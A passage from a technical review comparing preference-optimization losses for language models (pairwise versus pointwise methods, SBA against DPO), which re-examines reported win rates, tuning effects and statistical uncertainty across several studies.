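Gorbatovski and colleagues found a much larger difference between two groups of four methods. DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO (odds ratio preference optimization) are pairwise, meaning their losses depend only on the difference between the scores of the two responses. Cal-DPO, NCA (noise contrastive alignment), APO-Zero (a form of anchored preference optimization) and ASFT (aligned supervised fine-tuning) are pointwise, meaning their losses contain separate terms for each response.

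The table gives each method's best AlpacaEval 2 win rate with Llama 3.1 8B, the average of its three best settings, and its average accuracy on mathematics with Qwen2.5 14B.

| Method | Type | AlpacaEval 2, best (%) | AlpacaEval 2, top three (%) | Mathematics (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Pairwise | 26.8 | 26.2 | 32.8 |
| IPO | Pairwise | 28.2 | 27.1 | 32.3 |
| SimPO | Pairwise | 27.7 | 27.0 | 31.5 |
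| ORPO | Pairwise | 28.3 | 25.7 | 32.8 |
| APO-Zero | Pointwise | 23.2 | 22.5 | 30.8 |
| NCA | Pointwise | 23.2 | 22.5 | 30.8 |
| Cal-DPO | Pointwise | 23.2 | 22.8 | 31.0 |
| ASFT | Pointwise | 20.8 | 20.3 | 30.8 |

Every pairwise method beat every pointwise one on all three measures. Gorbatovski and colleagues also found the same result with Mistral 7B on AlpacaEval 2 and on ArenaHard, a benchmark of 500 difficult queries. Eight methods can be divided into two groups of four in 70 ways, so if the groups were arbitrary, a perfect split in the predicted direction would occur 1 time in 70. Results were mixed with the 3-billion-parameter Llama model, and on Reddit summaries a pointwise method, APO-Zero, had the highest win rate at 92.6 per cent.

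The methods within each group also differ in other ways, including their scoring rules and whether they use a reference model. Three comparisons hold these factors constant. The first is between ORPO and ASFT, which both calculate a response's score from the odds that the model produces it and use the log score with a logistic link. They differ only in whether the loss applies to the difference between two scores or to each score separately. For the other two comparisons, Gorbatovski and colleagues built pairwise and pointwise versions of the score formulas from AlphaPO and f-DPO.

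| Formula for a response's score | Qwen2.5 7B, pairwise and pointwise (%) | Qwen2.5 14B, pairwise and pointwise (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Odds (ORPO and ASFT) | 29.7, 29.0 | 32.8, 30.8 |
| AlphaPO | 29.5, 29.2 | 31.6, 29.2 |
| f-DPO, forward KL | 26.7, 26.4 | 28.4, 27.5 |

The pairwise version does better in all six comparisons, though at 7 billion parameters the gaps are at most 0.7 points. The scoring rule and link are the same within each comparison, so they can't explain the gaps. In these experiments, what the rule was applied to mattered more than which rule was used.

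Gorbatovski and colleagues attribute the difference to how each loss treats the general level of the scores for a prompt. Suppose the preferred response has a score of 3 and the other a score of 1. The pairwise logistic loss pushes the first score up and the second down, each with a weight of 0.12. The pointwise version pushes the first up with a weight of 0.05 and the second down with a weight of 0.73. Lowering both scores by 2 leaves the pairwise weights unchanged but reduces the pointwise loss. Pointwise training therefore adjusts the level of the scores even when the ranking is right, which may leave a model of limited capacity with less capacity for difficult pairs.

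Gorbatovski and colleagues tested this explanation by training tiny networks on artificial preferences. When they raised the input scores of both responses on half the prompts, a gap appeared between pairwise and pointwise accuracy. The gap was clearest in networks with about three hidden units and disappeared above four. Without the raised scores, the two methods were equally accurate at every network size. The language models showed a similar pattern, with the largest gap on tasks of intermediate difficulty. But the researchers matched the tiny networks to the language models by comparing their results, so the similarity is only weak evidence for the explanation.

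DPO's loss depends only on the difference between the two responses' scores, so both responses can become less likely during training. Pairwise methods still performed better in these comparisons. A training method can therefore fix one weakness of DPO and still produce worse responses overall.

Tuning had larger effects than the choice among pairwise losses. The original versions of ORPO and ASFT have no β, and adding and tuning one raised ASFT's win rate on Reddit summaries by 43.4 points and ORPO's by 7.0. In a separate experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, Gorbatovski and colleagues moved the ordinary fine-tuning part of ORPO's loss into its own stage, which raised ORPO's AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 14.8 to 24.1 per cent.

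### Losses that share DPO's optimum

Only one pair of losses in Tang and colleagues' trade-off curves has a common optimum. Kim and colleagues compared several losses that share an optimum, all from their Bregman family. A small experiment by Zhou and colleagues with capped exponential losses is less useful for this comparison, because the caps also move the optimum.

For dialogue, Kim and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B for one pass through Anthropic HH, with β = 0.1 and the same learning rate for every loss. GPT-4 compared each model's responses with the preferred responses in the dataset and with those of the model before preference training. The table also shows entropy, which measures how varied a model's responses are.

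| Loss | Win rate against preferred responses (%) | Win rate against starting model (%) | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (DPO) | 48.5 | 71.5 | 2.80 |
| KLIEP | 48.5 | 71.5 | 2.90 |
| LSIF | 50.5 | 72.5 | 2.91 |
| SBA | 57.0 | 77.0 | 3.01 |

With β = 0.5, GPT-J's summaries of Reddit posts had a win rate against preferred summaries of 47.0 per cent with DPO and 61.0 per cent with SBA. If the scoring rule caused these gains of 8.5 and 14 points, the choice of rule would matter a great deal.

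Each win rate comes from 100 test prompts. GPT-4 judged each pair of responses twice, once in each order to reduce the effect of position, which gave 200 verdicts per win rate. If the two verdicts on a prompt are independent, the standard error of a win rate near one half is 3.5 percentage points. If they always agree, the second adds no information and the standard error is 5 points. The next table gives approximate 95 per cent intervals for SBA's lead over DPO under each assumption, treating the two win rates as independent.

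| Task | SBA's lead over DPO | Interval, independent verdicts | Interval, identical verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | 8.5 points | −1 to 18 | −5 to 22 |
| Summaries | 14 points | 4 to 24 | 0 to 28 |

The intervals would be narrower if both models answered the same prompts and tended to do well on the same ones, and wider if they included variation between training runs that differ only in random seed. The lead in dialogue is therefore compatible with no difference, while the lead on summaries is harder to attribute to chance. Detecting a true difference of 5 points 80% of the time takes about 1,600 independent verdicts for each model.

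### One scoring rule at two scales

SBA's 57.0 per cent win rate in dialogue is also the best result from eight settings of its exponent, λ. The lowest of the eight win rates was 46.0 per cent and the average was 51.8. Their standard deviation was 4.3 points, about what sampling error alone would produce. Even if all eight settings were equally good, the best would exceed the average by about 5 to 7 points, and the actual gap was 5.2. The win rates rise and fall fairly smoothly as λ increases, which is some evidence of a real effect, but SBA's average lead over DPO was only about 3 points.

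Kim and colleagues' check on scaling is stronger evidence against attributing the measured differences to the scoring rule. BA, the unscaled version of SBA, is SBA multiplied by 4(λ + 1). At a given λ, the two have the same scoring rule, link and optimum. Kim and colleagues trained both with the same β and learning rate.

| λ | BA is SBA multiplied by | Win rate, BA (%) | Win rate, SBA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
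| −0.5 | 2 | 49.0 | 48.0 |
| 0 (KLIEP) | 4 | 48.5 | 53.5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 50.5 | 52.5 |
| 1 (LSIF) | 8 | 50.5 | 56.5 |

At λ = 1, multiplying the loss by a constant is associated with a 6-point difference in win rate, nearly as large as the 8-point difference between SBA and DPO. Either the size of the training steps strongly affects the win rate, or the measurements are noisy enough to produce such a gap by chance. Noise may be the likelier explanation, because Kim and colleagues' optimiser, RMSprop, rescales its steps and so should cancel most of a constant factor, though clipping the gradients would prevent full cancellation. Either way, the gap between SBA and DPO is not good evidence about the effect of the scoring rule.

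SBA also did not consistently beat the log score with other margins. Kim and colleagues applied it to two versions of f-DPO, which define the margin differently. Their best results from four values of λ were win rates of 39.5 per cent with SBA against 34.5 with the log score for one version, and 55.0 against 52.0 for the other. Averaged over the four values, SBA led by about 1 point for each version. At λ = 1, which was among the best values with DPO's margin, SBA did 3 to 3.5 points worse than the log score.

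In the summarisation experiment, Kim and colleagues used λ = −0.5, which is the exponential loss with β halved. The same setting scored 48.0 per cent in dialogue, against 48.5 for DPO. If the scoring rule's 14-point advantage on summaries is real, it must depend on the task, the model or the other settings.

### Would separate tuning close the gap?

A loss that increases margins faster has much the same effect as a higher learning rate or a longer run. At λ = 1.2, the best value for dialogue, SBA gives a weight of 0.5 to a pair with a margin of zero and about 55 to a pair with a margin of 4.5. DPO gives the same pairs weights of 0.5 and 0.01. Clipping sets SBA's weight to zero once the margin reaches 4.6. In a single pass through the data, a loss like SBA can move the model much further than DPO would at the same settings, even though both have the same optimum.

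Kim and colleagues used the same settings for every loss, taken from the original DPO experiments, but these were probably not the best for DPO. On Reddit summaries, Gorbatovski and colleagues found that DPO worked best with β = 0.05, a tenth of Kim and colleagues' value, and a slightly higher learning rate. Their tuned DPO model beat the reference summaries 91.2 per cent of the time, compared with 47.0 per cent for Kim and colleagues' model. The two studies used different base models and judges, so tuning explains only an unknown part of this gap. Still, a lower β lets DPO move further from the reference model, which might well bring it level with SBA.

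SBA's higher entropy is the best reason to doubt that tuning would remove the whole difference. Preference training usually makes responses less varied, and DPO reduced the Pythia model's entropy from 3.51 to 2.80. Lowering β to raise DPO's win rate would probably reduce entropy further, but SBA had both a higher win rate and higher entropy than DPO. To settle this, researchers would need to train models with both losses over a range of β values and learning rates and compare the curves, as Tang and colleagues did with KL divergence.

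Comparing results for the same method across studies gives some idea of how much tuning can affect them. Kim and colleagues' results for Mistral-7B on AlpacaEval 2 include baseline figures from the SimPO paper. Gorbatovski and colleagues trained the same base model on the same kind of data and also evaluated it on AlpacaEval 2.

| Mistral 7B, length-adjusted win rate | Figures in Kim and colleagues (%) | Gorbatovski and colleagues (%) |
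|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 8.4 | 6.9 |
| IPO | 11.8 | 24.5 |
| SimPO | 21.4 | 23.1 |
| SimPO's margin with SBA | 23.7 | – |

IPO went from almost 10 points behind SimPO to slightly ahead of it in the second group's results, and its win rate more than doubled, even though that group started from a slightly weaker model. The loss was the same, but other details of training and evaluation may have contributed to the change. By comparison, replacing SimPO's logistic loss with a version of SBA added 2.3 points. A new loss can easily appear better than IPO when its inventors compare it with an old IPO result.

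On ArenaHard, however, Gorbatovski and colleagues' tuned Mistral models ranked in the opposite order, scoring 22.3 per cent with SimPO and 15.9 per cent with IPO. The ranking of two losses can therefore depend on the benchmark, even when each loss is tuned separately.

Kim and colleagues also replaced DPO's logistic loss on Mistral-7B and raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 15.1 to 19.1 per cent. This benchmark has 805 prompts, so the gain is statistically more reliable than the one in dialogue. But the scoring rule was not the only difference, because the DPO figure again came from the SimPO paper and the new loss was a blend of SBA and the logistic loss with clipped ratios.

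### What each comparison varied

Win rates show which model's text a judge prefers, but not how accurately either model predicts raters' choices. Two models can write equally good text while one gives a preference a probability of 0.8 and the other gives it 0.99. Researchers could measure this accuracy with little effort by converting the models' margins on held-out pairs into probabilities and comparing them with several raters' votes. Li and colleagues measured probabilities, but in judge models that have no margin or link function.

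The table lists these comparisons together with Nishimori and colleagues' experiments on mislabelled pairs. "Tuned" means the researchers tried several values of β for each loss.

| Comparison | Scoring rule | Link | β | Data | Outcome measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues, logistic and Savage | Varied | Same | Tuned | Two sets of labels | Win rate, KL divergence |
| Tang and colleagues, all six losses | Varied | Varied | Tuned | Two sets of labels | Win rate, KL divergence |
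| Gorbatovski and colleagues, DPO and IPO | Varied | Varied | Tuned | Three tasks | Win rate, accuracy in mathematics |
| Gorbatovski and colleagues, matched pairwise and pointwise losses | Same | Same | Tuned | Mathematics | Accuracy in mathematics |
| Kim and colleagues, dialogue | Varied | Same | Same, 0.1 | One dataset | Win rate, diversity |
| Kim and colleagues, summaries | Varied | Same | Same, 0.5 | One dataset | Win rate, diversity |
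| Nishimori and colleagues, language models | Varied | No link for symmetric losses | Same, 0.1 | Two datasets, several flip rates | Win rate |
| Li and colleagues, judge models | Varied | None | None | One training set | Probabilities, agreement with raters |
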